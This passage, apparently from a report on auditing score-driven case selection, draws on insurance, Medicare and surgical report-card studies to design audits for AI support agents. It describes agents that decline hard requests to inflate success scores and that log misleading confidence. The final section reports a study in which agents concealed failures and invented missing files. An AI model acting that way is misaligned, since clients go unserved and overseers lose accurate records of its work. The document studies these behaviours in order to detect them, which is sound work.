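Finding no correlation is weaker evidence. Cautious people may buy more insurance and also drive more safely, which would hide the effect of private knowledge. An agent might similarly decline requests that are hard for it but easy for staff. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues found a positive correlation in French insurance data (*Asymmetric information in insurance*), while the review *Testing for Adverse Selection* reports that studies found one in some markets but not others.

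### Data that the provider had and the score ignored

An auditor can also look for the hidden feature directly. Finkelstein and Poterba (2006) did this for British annuities in *Testing for Asymmetric Information Using 'Unused Observables' in Insurance Markets*. An annuity pays an income for life, so an insurer loses money on buyers who live unusually long. The researchers looked for facts about buyers that insurers did not use to set prices, but that predicted both how much the buyers bought and how long they lived.

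One such fact was where the buyer lived. Insurers knew it but did not use it to set prices, so the effect was the same as if only the buyers had known. Differences in buyers' caution also do not distort this test, which is an advantage over the correlation test.

For the support agent, the auditor would take the original messages, note whether each has a correct order number, and ask two questions about requests in the same class:

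- Does the order number predict whether the agent attempts the request?
- Does it predict whether the request gets solved?

If the order number affects both whether a request is attempted and whether it would succeed, selection can occur through it. A feature that affects only attempts does not bias the score, nor does one that affects only success, provided it is equally common among attempted and declined requests. Checking the effect on success again requires outcomes for declined requests, for instance from staff.

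Brown and colleagues ran a similar check on the ten most common disease groups, split by sex. After the reform, but not before it, people were more likely to join a private plan if they belonged to a group the new formula overpaid for. One disease group combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although breast cancer cost about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. Women in this group became more likely to join private plans, but men did not.

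The auditor must also guard against chance findings. Of 100 irrelevant features, about five will seem to predict attempts at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor can search for features in one half of the requests and test the promising ones in the other half.

Once the auditor finds such a feature, they can adjust the score for it. British insurers later began using postcodes to price annuities. In the example, splitting the medium class by order number leaves one half with no attempts, so the auditor can report only a range for the agent's success rate, from 75.3% to 90.3%. This range is less precise than 89.5%, but it includes the true figure. The provider may then select on another feature, as the Medicare reform suggests.

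### Reviewing declined cases later

Some hidden features become known after the decision. Staff who take over a declined request may discover that the client has two accounts or that an earlier refund failed. The auditor can wait a month, draw random samples of attempted and declined requests from the same class, and ask reviewers to rate each request's difficulty using everything learned since.

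Hindsight can distort these ratings. A reviewer who knows that a request took three weeks will probably call it hard, even if it took that long only because someone lost it. Reviewers should therefore not see the result, who handled the request or how long it took. They should rate the request on facts that were already true when the client wrote, such as the second account.

The auditor should then check which of those facts the agent could have found. If the declined requests were harder only because of something absent from the agent's data, the agent could not have selected on it directly. It may still have used a related clue, or the difference may be due to chance.

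Later deaths provided this kind of evidence in Medicare, because the survey recorded them for everyone. Brown and colleagues found that members of private plans were 1.4 percentage points less likely to die in a given year than people in traditional Medicare. After the reform, adjusting for the new risk score removed less than 30% of the gap, so members seem to have been healthier in ways the score missed. Better care could also have reduced deaths, but Newhouse and colleagues consider the 11% to 21% difference seen in 1998 too large for care to explain.

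### How strong a hidden feature would have to be

When none of these tests is possible, the auditor can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden feature would have to be to overturn the result.

Suppose a rival agent attempts all 1,000 requests and solves 87.0%. The first agent has a standardised rate of 89.5%, so it seems to lead by 2.5 points. Let G be the gap, in percentage points, between its success rate on the medium requests it attempts and the rate it would have on those it declines. Its true rate is then:

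89.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 × G

The lead disappears when 0.15 × G = 2.5, or G is about 16.7, so the agent is better than its rival only if it would solve more than 78.3% of the medium requests it declined.

If a single yes-or-no feature causes the gap, its size depends on two things:

G = effect of the feature on success × difference in how common it is

The second factor is the difference between the share of attempted medium requests that have the feature and the share of declined medium requests that have it. The table shows how large this difference would have to be to cancel the lead.

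| Effect of the feature on the success rate | Difference needed to cancel the lead |
|---|---|
| 10 points | Impossible |
| 20 points | 83 points |
| 30 points | 56 points |
| 40 points | 42 points |

A feature that raises success by 30 points would cancel the lead if, for instance, 78% of the attempted medium requests and 22% of the declined ones had it. A feature that raises success by less than 16.7 points could not cancel the lead, even if every attempted request had it and no declined one did. In the example, having an order number raises success by 30 points, and every attempted medium request has one while no declined one does, so the first agent's true rate is 85.0% and the rival is better.

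The calculation does not show whether such a feature exists, but the auditor can judge how plausible it is by comparing it with recorded features. The difference between medium and hard requests is 40 points, so a hidden feature worth 20 or 30 would not be extraordinary. The Medicare formula shows why auditors should not assume that unrecorded features are minor. It explained 11% of the variation in spending, whereas earlier research suggests that insurers could predict at least 20% to 25%, so the formula missed about half of what they could predict.

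If the agent also declined easy or hard requests, the auditor would need a separate gap for each class. The auditor could then report which combinations of gaps would reverse the ranking.

### Why the gap may be wider for AI

A surgeon can often explain why an operation looked risky, but an AI agent's decision whether to attempt a task may depend on a combination of wording, timing and past purchases that no reviewer would think to name. The agent may also be partly able to predict whether it will succeed.

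Auditors of AI have one advantage over auditors of surgeons because a company can store everything the agent received. The auditor can train a separate model on the stored requests to predict which requests in a class the agent will attempt and which it will solve. This extends the test for unused data to the full text, without anyone having to guess the pattern first. The model can still miss selection based on the agent's own estimate of its abilities.

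In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested how well six open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, predict their own success on mathematics and science questions. Before answering, each model had to choose whether to solve the question or pass it to a stronger system. The researchers determined the right choice by having the model attempt each question five times. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one attempt was correct, and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three were.

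The main measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the two choices and is 1 for perfect decisions. For each choice, it combines how often the model was right when it made that choice with how often it made that choice when it should have. Without special training, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.74. The researchers then trained them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. Scores rose to between 0.57 and 0.89, and the models' ability to solve the questions hardly changed.

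An agent can inflate its adjusted score even if it is only moderately good at predicting which requests it will fail. Of the 300 medium requests, the support agent would solve 240 and fail 60. Suppose it declines 40 of the 60 it would fail and, by mistake, 48 of the 240 it would solve, so its predictions have a macro-F1 of about 0.70. It then solves 192 of the 212 it attempts, or 90.6%, and its standardised rate rises from 85.0% to 88.2%.

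An outside predictor may not predict a model's success as well as the model can learn to. In a comparison on mathematics, separate components that predicted success without changing the model scored 0.62 to 0.73, while models trained to assess themselves scored 0.84 to 0.85. But for one model, checking whether five answers agreed scored 0.78, almost as high as the 0.80 for trained self-assessment. An auditor who can rerun an agent on copies of its requests may therefore recover much of what the agent could predict about its own success.

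The share of cases that a model declines is a poor guide to how well it chooses which ones to decline. One model trained to imitate written examples chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve. Yet only 79.0% of its choices were right, fewer than if it had attempted every question.

Training can greatly improve a model's ability to predict its own success, and a developer might have good reasons to do so, such as sending difficult questions to a stronger model. But these were small models answering exam-style questions, so the scores don't measure how well a current commercial agent predicts its success on clients' requests.

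### Logging confidence before the attempt

A company can have the agent record its estimated chance of success for every request before it decides whether to attempt it. Each entry should have a time stamp and be impossible to change later. If the agent records an average of 95% for the medium requests it attempts and 65% for those it declines, the auditor can see the hidden split without knowing about order numbers.

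An audit can rely on the agent's reported confidence only if the agent has nothing to gain from a misleading estimate. Training can reward misleading estimates even if the agent has no intention to deceive. If the score gives more credit for solving requests on which the agent reported low confidence, training on that score will favour low reports for requests the agent is about to solve, much as hospitals could gain by exaggerating how ill their patients were. If the developer instead penalises signs of selection, training will favour similar reports for attempted and declined requests. An agent that records 80% for every medium-difficulty request would then appear to have chosen at random which ones to attempt.

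Rewarding an agent for accurately reporting its chance of success encourages honest reports only on the requests it attempts. A common penalty is (c − y)², where c is the reported chance and y is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance is p, the expected penalty is lowest when c = p. But a declined request has no y, so the penalty cannot be calculated for it.

The penalty can also encourage selection. Even when the agent honestly reports its chance of success, p, the penalty averages p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 when p is 95% and 0.23 when p is 65%. If the developer averages the penalty over attempted requests only, the agent can improve its accuracy score by declining requests whose outcome is less certain.

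The company should therefore keep the log out of both training and scoring, and check it with forced attempts. For example, it can have the agent attempt copies of 100 declined medium requests chosen at random. If the agent had recorded an 80% chance of success for these requests but solves only 65, the 15-point gap exceeds the margin of error of about 9 points, and the auditor should not rely on the log. The agent must put as much effort into these attempts as into any others, or a low success rate could reflect a lack of effort rather than a misleading estimate.

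## Telling score-driven selection from sound triage

An agent that declines requests it would probably fail may be protecting its score or its clients, and the list of declined requests can look the same either way. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to work out which requests the agent should have declined and whether the score influenced its decisions.

### When declining is right

Declining is right when a client can expect more from a hand-off than from an attempt. Suppose a solved request is worth 10 to the client, a failed attempt costs 20 and a hand-off is worth 6. If p is the chance of success, the agent should attempt the request when:

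10p − 20(1 − p) > 6

This means p must be above 26/30, or about 87%. In general, the threshold is:

(value of a hand-off + cost of a failure) / (value of a success + cost of a failure)

The rule is a form of Chow's reject option, a classical result in pattern recognition. It usually assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer and t to a rejection, so a classifier should answer only if its chance of being right is above 1 − t. Here a failure is 30 worse than a success and a hand-off is 4 worse, so t is 4/30 and the threshold is again 87%.

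In the earlier example, the support agent's chance of success is above this threshold only on easy requests, so it should decline the rest. But if nobody picks up its hand-offs, they are worth 0 and the threshold drops to 20/30, or 67%. The agent should then also attempt the medium requests, where its chance of success is 80%. The last two columns show the total value to clients.

| Requests attempted | Success among attempted | Hand-offs worth 6 | Hand-offs worth 0 |
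|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 85% | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| 600 easy, 300 medium | 90% | 6,900 | 6,300 |
| 600 easy only | 95% | 7,500 | 5,100 |

The policy with the 95% success rate is the best in one column and the worst in the other, depending on how many hand-offs staff pick up. An attempt at a medium request is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, so if abandoned hand-offs are worth nothing, declining such a request is right only when staff pick up more than two-thirds of hand-offs.

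The success rate sets a different threshold, the agent's current average. An agent averaging 95% protects its score by declining a request with a 90% chance of success, although an attempt is worth 7 to the client and a hand-off only 6. Requests with chances between 87% and 95% are therefore the most useful to an auditor, because the score favours declining them and the client's interest favours attempting them. Below 87%, both favour declining.

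The company that uses the agent should consult its clients and set these values before the audit. Otherwise, a vendor could justify almost any refusal by claiming that failures are very expensive. For example, if a failure cost 100, the threshold would be 96% and the agent should decline even the easy requests.

### Three tests of motive and effect

The auditor can ask:

- Does declining change when somebody introduces, alters or withdraws the score?
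- Does declining bunch near a target or a deadline?
- What happens to the declined cases?

Publishing a success rate does not change a client's prospects, so if a provider starts declining more cases of the same kind when a score appears, and nothing else has changed, the score is the likely reason. The change may still be an improvement, for example if publicity makes surgeons stop performing useless operations.

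Bunching is informative because sound triage should not depend on how the month has gone so far. Suppose an agent has solved 805 of the 900 requests it has attempted this month, and its vendor earns a bonus at 90%. If its next 100 attempts have the usual mix of difficulty, it will finish at about 89.0%, but if they are all easy, it will finish at about 90.0%. The auditor can check whether the agent declines more medium requests in months like this than in months when the target is safe or out of reach. A rise in declines could also have an innocent explanation, as with the British doctors who searched for valid exceptions at the end of the payment year.

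Following up the declined cases shows whether declining harmed the clients, but not why the provider declined them.

### Angioplasty in states that publish death rates

New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania publish death rates after angioplasty (percutaneous coronary intervention). *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared 49,660 Medicare heart-attack patients in these states with 48,142 in seven nearby states that did not publish death rates. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in the other seven.

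States differ in many ways, so the change in Massachusetts, which began publishing during the study, is a better test. The table gives the share of patients who had angioplasty.

| Patients | Massachusetts, before and after | Non-reporting states, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks | 40.6% to 41.1% | 41.8% to 45.6% | −3.3 points |
| With shock or cardiac arrest | 44.2% to 43.9% | 36.6% to 44.8% | −8.5 points |

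Both relative changes were statistically significant, and the larger one was among the patients most likely to damage a doctor's score. But Massachusetts doctors' rates stayed flat while those elsewhere rose. For the sickest patients, Massachusetts started with a much higher rate than the other states and finished with about the same rate, so the other states may simply have caught up.

Doctors' own accounts make the score a more likely explanation. *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018), from the Boston hospital BIDMC, describes a survey sent to 456 cardiologists in Massachusetts and New York. Cardiovascular Business' *Public reporting of PCI outcomes affects cardiologists’ decision-making* reports that 149 responded. Of these, 65% said they had avoided angioplasty at least twice because of their published results, and 59% said colleagues sometimes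 or often pressed them to avoid it when a patient might die. Doctors who dislike public reporting may have been more likely to respond. But even if none of the 307 who didn't respond had avoided a case, the share would be about 21% of those surveyed. BIDMC describes the avoided procedures as medically indicated, so avoiding them was not sound triage.

The overall effect on patients is less clear. KFF Health News' *Revealing Angioplasty Outcomes Didn’t Improve Patient Mortality* reports that Joynt and colleagues thought the missing procedures might have been futile or unnecessary, or that doctors might have avoided patients who needed them. The researchers found no difference in deaths between the two groups of states.

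This only weakly supports the kinder explanation. Suppose 5 in every 100 patients missed out on an angioplasty that would have cut their risk of death by 5 percentage points. The overall death rate would rise by only 0.25 points. If 12% of patients died, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.4 points between groups of this size.

*Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality* found that heart-attack patients in reporting states had 21% higher odds of dying in hospital than those in non-reporting states. The odds were 30% higher among patients who did not have angioplasty and 29% lower among those who did. As with bypass surgery, selection alone could explain the better results of treated patients, so the figure for all patients is more reliable. That figure suggests that selection harmed patients, although unrecorded differences between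 the states could also explain it.

### New York stops counting patients in shock

The same test works in reverse when a state removes cases from a score. *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* (Zimmet, 2016) reports that about 0.6% of patients die after planned angioplasty, compared with more than 40% of those in shock. Five patients in shock would therefore add about two deaths to a doctor's record, while 200 planned patients would add about one. New York began excluding patients in shock from the score as a trial in 2006 and made the change permanent in 2008. If the score had kept doctors from treating these patients, their treatment should then have increased faster in New York than elsewhere.

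McCabe and colleagues found that it did in a study of 45,977 patients who were in shock after a heart attack, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). After adjustment, patients became 28% more likely to have angioplasty in New York and 9% more likely in a group of four other states. Their risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and 9% in the other states.

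Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, reached a different result by matching New York patients with similar patients in Michigan, which did not publish death rates.

| Period | Angioplasty in New York | Angioplasty in Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–05, New York counts patients in shock | 31.1% | 41.2% |
| 2006–07, trial exclusion | 39.8% | 52.6% |
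| From 2008, permanent exclusion | 40.7% | 57.8% |

The rate rose by 9.6 points in New York but by 16.6 in Michigan, and comparisons with New Jersey and California gave similar results. The two studies agree about New York, where McCabe and colleagues found a rise from 30.5% to 39.7%, but disagree about what would have happened there without the change. McCabe and colleagues' comparison group included Massachusetts, where report cards may have held treatment back. That would make the rise in New York look larger, but Massachusetts is much smaller than California, so its inclusion probably explains only part of the disagreement.

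The exclusion may also have changed which patients doctors recorded as in shock. Zimmet notes that right heart catheterisation became more common among patients in shock after the change, but less common among heart-attack patients generally. The test is one way to show that a patient qualifies for exclusion. If doctors began to record milder cases as shock, treatment and survival rates would both rise, even if they were no more willing to take risks.

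A narrower exclusion had no visible effect. In 2010 New York stopped counting selected patients with cardiac arrest and coma. *Management of Patients with Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and colleagues, 2017) found that cardiac-arrest patients there were 21% less likely to have angioplasty than those in other states before the change and 18% less likely after it. Chance could explain the drop from 21% to 18%. A doctor who can't be sure that a case will qualify for exclusion still has a reason to avoid it.

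Doctors may also overestimate the risk to their scores. Healio (2017) reports that including patients in shock did not significantly change the adjusted death rates of New York's hospitals or doctors. However, this analysis covered only patients doctors had agreed to treat. New York's experience fits score-driven selection, but it is weak evidence that removing cases from a score leads doctors to treat them again, because the comparison states are disputed.

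### Scoring hospitals, then surgeons

A scoring program can also change whom it names. New York's first report cards for bypass surgery named only hospitals. The newspaper Newsday then sued for the surgeons' results and published them in December 1991. *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* (Yang Zhang, 2011) used this change to separate the hospitals' incentives from the surgeons'. A hospital can improve its score by giving its riskiest patients to its best surgeon, who has little reason to object until she has a published score of her own.

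Zhang studied 10,282 bypass operations between 1986 and 1993 on patients who had arrived as emergencies after a heart attack, because these patients had little choice of surgeon. A simplified version of the regression is:

M = b₀ + b₁R + b₂(R × P) + b₃(R × Q) + controls

- M is the surgeon's risk-adjusted death rate, so a lower number means a better surgeon.
- R is 1 for a risky patient, such as one with heart failure, and 0 otherwise.
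- P is 1 in 1990–91, when only hospitals had scores.
- Q is 1 in 1992–93, when surgeons had them too.

The regression controls for hospital, so it compares surgeons who work in the same place. A negative b₂ means risky patients moved to better surgeons after hospital scores appeared. If b₃ is higher than b₂, surgeon scores weakened that effect.

Zhang found no statewide effect of either hospital or surgeon scores. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, however, risky patients shifted towards surgeons with lower death rates after hospital scores were introduced, an improvement of about 0.2 percentage points relative to the surgeons who treated other patients. The improvement disappeared after surgeon scores were introduced. Much of it had come from sending risky patients to the very best surgeons, so its disappearance is consistent with those surgeons becoming less willing to take them.

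Zhang suggests that competition made Manhattan's hospitals and surgeons more sensitive to scores, but calls this effect "not very strong". All the Manhattan hospitals were teaching hospitals, and when Zhang compared them only with other teaching hospitals, the later reversal was still clear but the initial improvement was not. Zhang found the Manhattan effect after a statewide test had shown no effect, and examining several regions makes a chance result more likely.

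New York has since made the opposite change for emergency angioplasty. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician level reports*, the state decided to remove these cases from doctors' individual results but keep them in hospitals' results, starting with the report for 2018–2021. Comparing how high-risk patients were treated before and after the change would test Zhang's explanation again.

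### Why the best providers may not select

Providers of different quality may also respond differently to a score. Chen (2009), in *Why Are Health Care Report Cards So Bad (Good)?*, models two surgeons of different quality over two periods. A report card after the first period shows how many patients each surgeon operated on and what share of them died. Patients in the second period use it to choose a surgeon, and each surgeon wants as many patients as possible over both periods.

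If both surgeons receive the same mix of patients, neither turns anyone away. The weaker one can lower his death rate only by operating on fewer people, so he can't match the better one on both death rate and number of operations. This is a theoretical argument for publishing the number of attempts next to any success rate.

The result changes if a referring doctor sends the sicker patients to the better surgeon. Suppose the weaker surgeon operates on 100 healthier patients and 4 die, while the better one operates on 100 sicker patients and 6 die. The better surgeon now looks worse and may turn away his sickest patients to show his quality. How many he turns away depends on the difference in skill:

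- If he is only slightly better, he gains little by proving it and turns away few patients. As the difference grows, so does the gain, and he turns away more.
- If he is clearly better, he can produce a combination of volume and deaths that the weaker surgeon can't match. The better he is, the fewer patients he has to turn away to do so.
- If he is far better, perhaps only 3 of his 100 sicker patients die. His results are then better even if he accepts everyone, so he turns nobody away.

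In Chen's model, the weaker surgeon accepts everyone because the report card reveals his quality anyway. This conflicts with the earlier argument that weak providers have an additional reason to select easy cases. The conclusions differ because patients in the model see volume as well as deaths and draw the right conclusion from both. The earlier argument is more realistic when clients see only a success rate. In either case, an auditor should test strong and weak providers separately, because an average could hide a response by one group.

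In Chen's model, surgeons select patients before the first report card and patients select surgeons after it, which also complicates comparisons between the two periods. If healthier patients then also seek out the better surgeon, the average surgical patient may become healthier even though no surgeon turns anyone away. Chen therefore recommends estimating the effect separately for each period.

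In the 2008 version of the paper, Chen finds partial support in Dranove and colleagues' estimate of the increase in operations, which was larger when they dated New York's report cards from 1993 instead of 1991. This support is slight because the same pattern would appear if surgeons took time to respond to the cards.

### Changing an AI agent's metric

A company can test whether the metric affects which requests an AI agent attempts by giving the agent the same requests under two different metrics and comparing its choices. No state could run this test on surgeons, because it could not send them the same patients under two different scores.

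The simplest version gives identical copies of the agent the same requests, tools and hand-off options, and varies only one sentence about how the company will evaluate them. Suppose the auditor uses 200 requests with a 90% chance of success, which the agent should attempt, and 200 with an 80% chance, which it should hand over. As before, a success is worth 10, a failure −20 and a hand-off 6.

| Stated metric | Attempts at 90% requests | Attempts at 80% requests | Expected value to clients |
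|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the client | 180 | 20 | 2,540 |
| Success among attempted | 60 | 10 | 2,440 |
| Success over eligible | 196 | 190 | 2,216 |

When the company scores success among attempted cases, the agent declines 120 more of the requests it should attempt. The clients' interests are the same in every row, so the metric is the likely cause. Scoring success over all eligible cases leads the agent to attempt requests it should decline, because a failure and a hand-off count the same. In this example, that error harms clients more.

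An agent may interpret the sentence stating the metric as an instruction, such as a request to be cautious. The auditor can add a copy with no stated metric to see what the agent does by default. Even if the stated metric makes no difference, the agent may have learned during training to select easy cases and may do so whatever metric is stated.

To test for a learned habit, the developer can train copies of the same starting model on different metrics and then give them the same new requests. The question-answering experiment described earlier did this, and a higher reward for refusing led to far more refusals. The developer should repeat the training several times for each metric, because results vary between runs. Making the agents attempt copies of the requests they declined would show whether training also changed their ability, since a more capable agent should attempt more.

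The vendor may respond to a metric even if the agent does not, for example by changing a confidence threshold or a routing rule. Suppose some customers change the metric in their contracts from success rate on attempted requests to value to the client, and coverage of requests with a 90% chance of success then rises from 50% to 70%. If coverage of such requests rises from 50% to 55% for customers who kept the old contract, the estimated effect of the new metric is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. The auditor should date the change from when the vendor learned of it. Zhang treated 1990 as the start for New York's hospitals because the hospitals already knew then that the report cards were coming.

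## Running the audits together on a deployed AI agent

A company can run all of these audits on a support agent from one log. It runs the easiest checks every day. Planted cases and instruments take more work, so the company uses them less often or when an easier check has found a possible problem. The full procedure is a proposal, but companies and researchers have tried some of its steps on AI systems.

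### What to log

For every request, the log needs seven fields before the agent starts work and an eighth later:

- request: the client's first message, word for word;
- arrival time: when the message reached the company, even if the agent opened it later;
- route: the rule or person that sent the request to the agent or to staff;
- difficulty estimate: the class that a fixed procedure assigns from the first message alone;
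- version: the model, its instructions and tools, and any filter or confidence threshold in force;
- decision: attempt, refuse, defer or ask for clarification;
- reason code: why the agent declined, with the client's choices kept separate from the agent's;
- later outcome: whether the client's problem was solved after a fixed period, such as seven days, and by whom.

Requests that go straight to staff need an entry too. If the agent gives up halfway, the company records a second decision and keeps the first.

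The version record has to cover more than the model, because a vendor can make an agent decline more often just by changing a threshold. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends recording identifiers for the model, its tool definitions and each control around it, such as an approval step.

Log entries can go missing by accident. In tests described in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), two processes writing to the same log at once lost 9.66% of the records without warning, and eight processes lost 31.32%. The company should therefore compare the log with its ticket system every day, before anyone treats a missing hard request as evidence of selection.

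### Which audits to run, and how often

The audits below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Audit | When | Tried on AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the log with the ticket system | Daily | A similar check, in an experiment |
| Coverage and attempt rates in each class | Daily, with an alarm | Overall rates, yes; alarms by difficulty are a proposal |
| Success at equal difficulty | Monthly | On test tasks; a proposal for live requests |
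| Review of 50 declined requests and their reason codes | Monthly | Proposal |
| Same saved requests for the old and new versions | At every release | On test questions; a proposal for live requests |
| Search for hidden features | Quarterly | Proposal |
| Planted pairs of easy and hard requests | Quarterly, or after an alarm | Similar pairs in simulations; a proposal for live traffic |
| Same requests under different metrics | When a contract or the training changes | In training experiments; a proposal for deployed agents |
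| Outages and random routing | Yearly, or to compare two agents | Proposal |

Coverage takes almost no work to calculate once the log exists, but random routing requires the company to give up some control over who handles its clients. The company should run the planted pairs every quarter without waiting for an alarm, because attempt rates do not reveal an agent that accepts hard requests but puts little effort into them.

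### An alarm rule and its false alarms

For monitoring surgeons, Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a running total called a risk-adjusted CUSUM. The same formula can follow an agent's decisions, with one total for each class of difficulty:

Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + mₜ)

- Xₜ is the total after request t. It starts at zero.
- mₜ is log(2 / (1 + p)) if the agent declines the request and log(1 / (1 + p)) if it attempts it.
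- p is the usual chance that the agent declines a request in that class.

The 2 makes the total sensitive to a doubling of the odds of declining. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of attempts cannot lower it so far that it hides later refusals.

Suppose the agent normally declines 5% of the requests in every class. Each decline then adds 0.64 to the total, and each attempt subtracts 0.05. According to Steiner and Woodall, an alarm limit of 2.9 gives one false alarm in about 1,300 cases at this decline rate. A standard approximation gives the other figures in the table for a company with 1,000 requests a month.

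| Alarm limit | False alarms a year | Hard requests before an alarm, if the agent starts declining 20% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | About 9 | About 30 |
| 5 | About 1 | About 55 |

The higher limit is probably better for a small team. With 100 hard requests a month, the team would still detect the change in two to three weeks.

Keeping a separate total for each class does not add false alarms here, since each request counts towards only one total. A second set of totals, for instance by topic, would roughly double the number of false alarms. A single total for all requests would be much less sensitive, because a rise from 5% to 20% in the rate for hard requests raises the overall rate only to 6.5%. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) similarly found, when monitoring the quality of language models' answers, that separate alarms detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a pooled alarm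 never did.

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for continuous monitoring. When Li repeated a test at the 5% level after every new observation, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) studied a system that uses CUSUM charts to monitor deaths in 122 patient groups at about 135 English hospital trusts. Each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, so the whole system could produce up to 17 false alarms a year. Of the 255 alerts between 2011 and 2013, about 49 may have been due to chance.

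Mortality fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, but much of the improvement came before the hospitals could have responded. The warning letters took about three months to arrive, and average monthly deaths had already fallen from 3.77 in the quarter before the alert to 2.49 in the quarter after it. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves, but a chance peak would also have fallen without any action. An auditor should therefore confirm an alarm on new requests before asking the vendor to explain it, and should not credit the vendor with a repair just because the rate has gone back down.

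### Matching patterns to explanations

If an agent's score rises while its attempts on hard requests fall, this suggests selection of easy cases. A rising score is consistent with real improvement when attempts stay stable in every class of request. Neither pattern is conclusive, and most other patterns also have two plausible explanations.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Audit that separates them |
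|---|---|---|
| Score rises; attempts on hard requests fall | Selection for the score, or better triage | Follow-up of declined requests; same requests under another metric |
| Score rises; attempts stay stable in every class | Real improvement, or selection on a hidden feature | Forced attempts at the same requests by both versions |
| Score rises; fewer hard requests arrive | Clients or routing rules send them elsewhere, or there are fewer hard problems | Count of all such work in the organisation |
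| Adjusted score rises; more requests are labelled hard | Harder work, or inflated labels | Relabelling of a random sample by a fixed procedure |
| Recorded success rises; clients return as often as before | False records of success, or new problems | Review of the returning clients' messages |
| Declines rise in every class on the same day | A more cautious version, or a broken tool | Replay with the old version and working tools |
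| Success changes in every class without a release | A change in the agent, or in the model that judges outcomes | New judgements of old answers that people have already graded |
| Agent accepts planted hard requests but declines real ones | Recognition of the test, or planted requests that are too easy | Replay of past real requests |
| Score falls; attempts on hard requests rise | Worse performance, or harder work | Comparison at equal difficulty |

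Suppose the score rises after a release while attempt rates stay the same. The auditor picks 200 medium requests at random, including ones the agent declined, and has both versions attempt copies of all 200. If the old version solves 160 and the new one 176, the agent has improved. If both solve 160, the new version has probably become better at choosing which medium requests to attempt.

Li tested the check on the judging model. It detected the change in all 60 runs where the judge was silently switched to another model, and Li's method also identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs after a change to the judge's instructions. These experiments concerned the quality of written answers, not the detection of selection.

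### How an agent differs from a hospital

In the English system, about nine months passed between a hospital crossing the threshold and the regulator finishing its investigation. A vendor that releases a new version every three weeks would replace its agent about 13 times in that period. Each version would also handle only about 70 of the support agent's hard requests, so a decline rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

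The alarm should therefore keep running across releases. If the company compares each version only with the one before it, a decline rate that rises by one point per release may never trigger the alarm. Comparing every version with the agent the company originally bought would reveal the gradual change. But *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when deployed agents learn or drift, so it is safest to compare each version with both the original agent and the previous version.

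All copies of an agent follow the same policy, whereas a hospital's results combine the decisions of many surgeons. Changing one threshold in an agent can therefore alter thousands of decisions in a day. The shared policy also means that customers can pool their records. Twenty companies with 100 hard requests each per month could detect the rise from 5% to 20% in about a day if they use the same version and settings.

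The company can also replay a saved request from the same starting point, whereas a hospital cannot treat the same patient twice that way. If the old version attempts 190 of 200 saved requests and the new one attempts 160, a change in clients can't explain the drop. The replay needs a copy of the company's records as they were when each request arrived, because a refund that has since gone through would change the task. Each version should run several times on each request, because an agent may not make the same decision every time. The company should replace some of the saved requests each quarter so that the vendor cannot tune the agent to them.

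The difficulty of a task is less stable for AI than for surgery. Suppose an agent attempts 70 of 100 hard requests. A year later, newer models easily solve 60 of the 100, and the auditor moves those 60 to the medium class. If the agent's 70 attempts included all of those 60 and 10 of the remaining 40, its coverage of hard requests appears to fall from 70% to 25%, although its decisions have not changed. The auditor should keep the old labels for comparisons over time and use the new labels only to compare current agents.

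### Agents that misstate their own work

Hospitals also write many of their own records, but an agent may be the only one that writes its log, and some agents close their own tickets.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents based on 11 models on 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as instructed, and checked whether the agents admitted the problem in their final reports.

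| Obstacle | What the agent failed to report | Average share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | That it could not read the file | 62.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | That the information was missing | 76.4% |
| Only a different file was readable | That it had used the other file | 53.6% |
| There was no download tool | That the download had failed | 72.1% |
| The file to download did not exist | That the download had failed | 60.7% |

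In the last two rows, agents also invented the missing file and passed it off as real in 22% and 45% of tasks. Rates varied widely between models. With the broken reading tool, GPT-4.1 concealed the failure in 27.5% of tasks and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. Explicitly telling three models to report problems and not to guess lowered their rates from 64–83% to 25–50%.

These rates are far above what a company should expect in ordinary use, because every task contained an obstacle. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Agents concealed fewer failures when the researchers stopped requiring answers in a fixed format. A log that accepts only "solved" or "declined" might also lead agents to conceal failures, so it should include a "could not complete" option.

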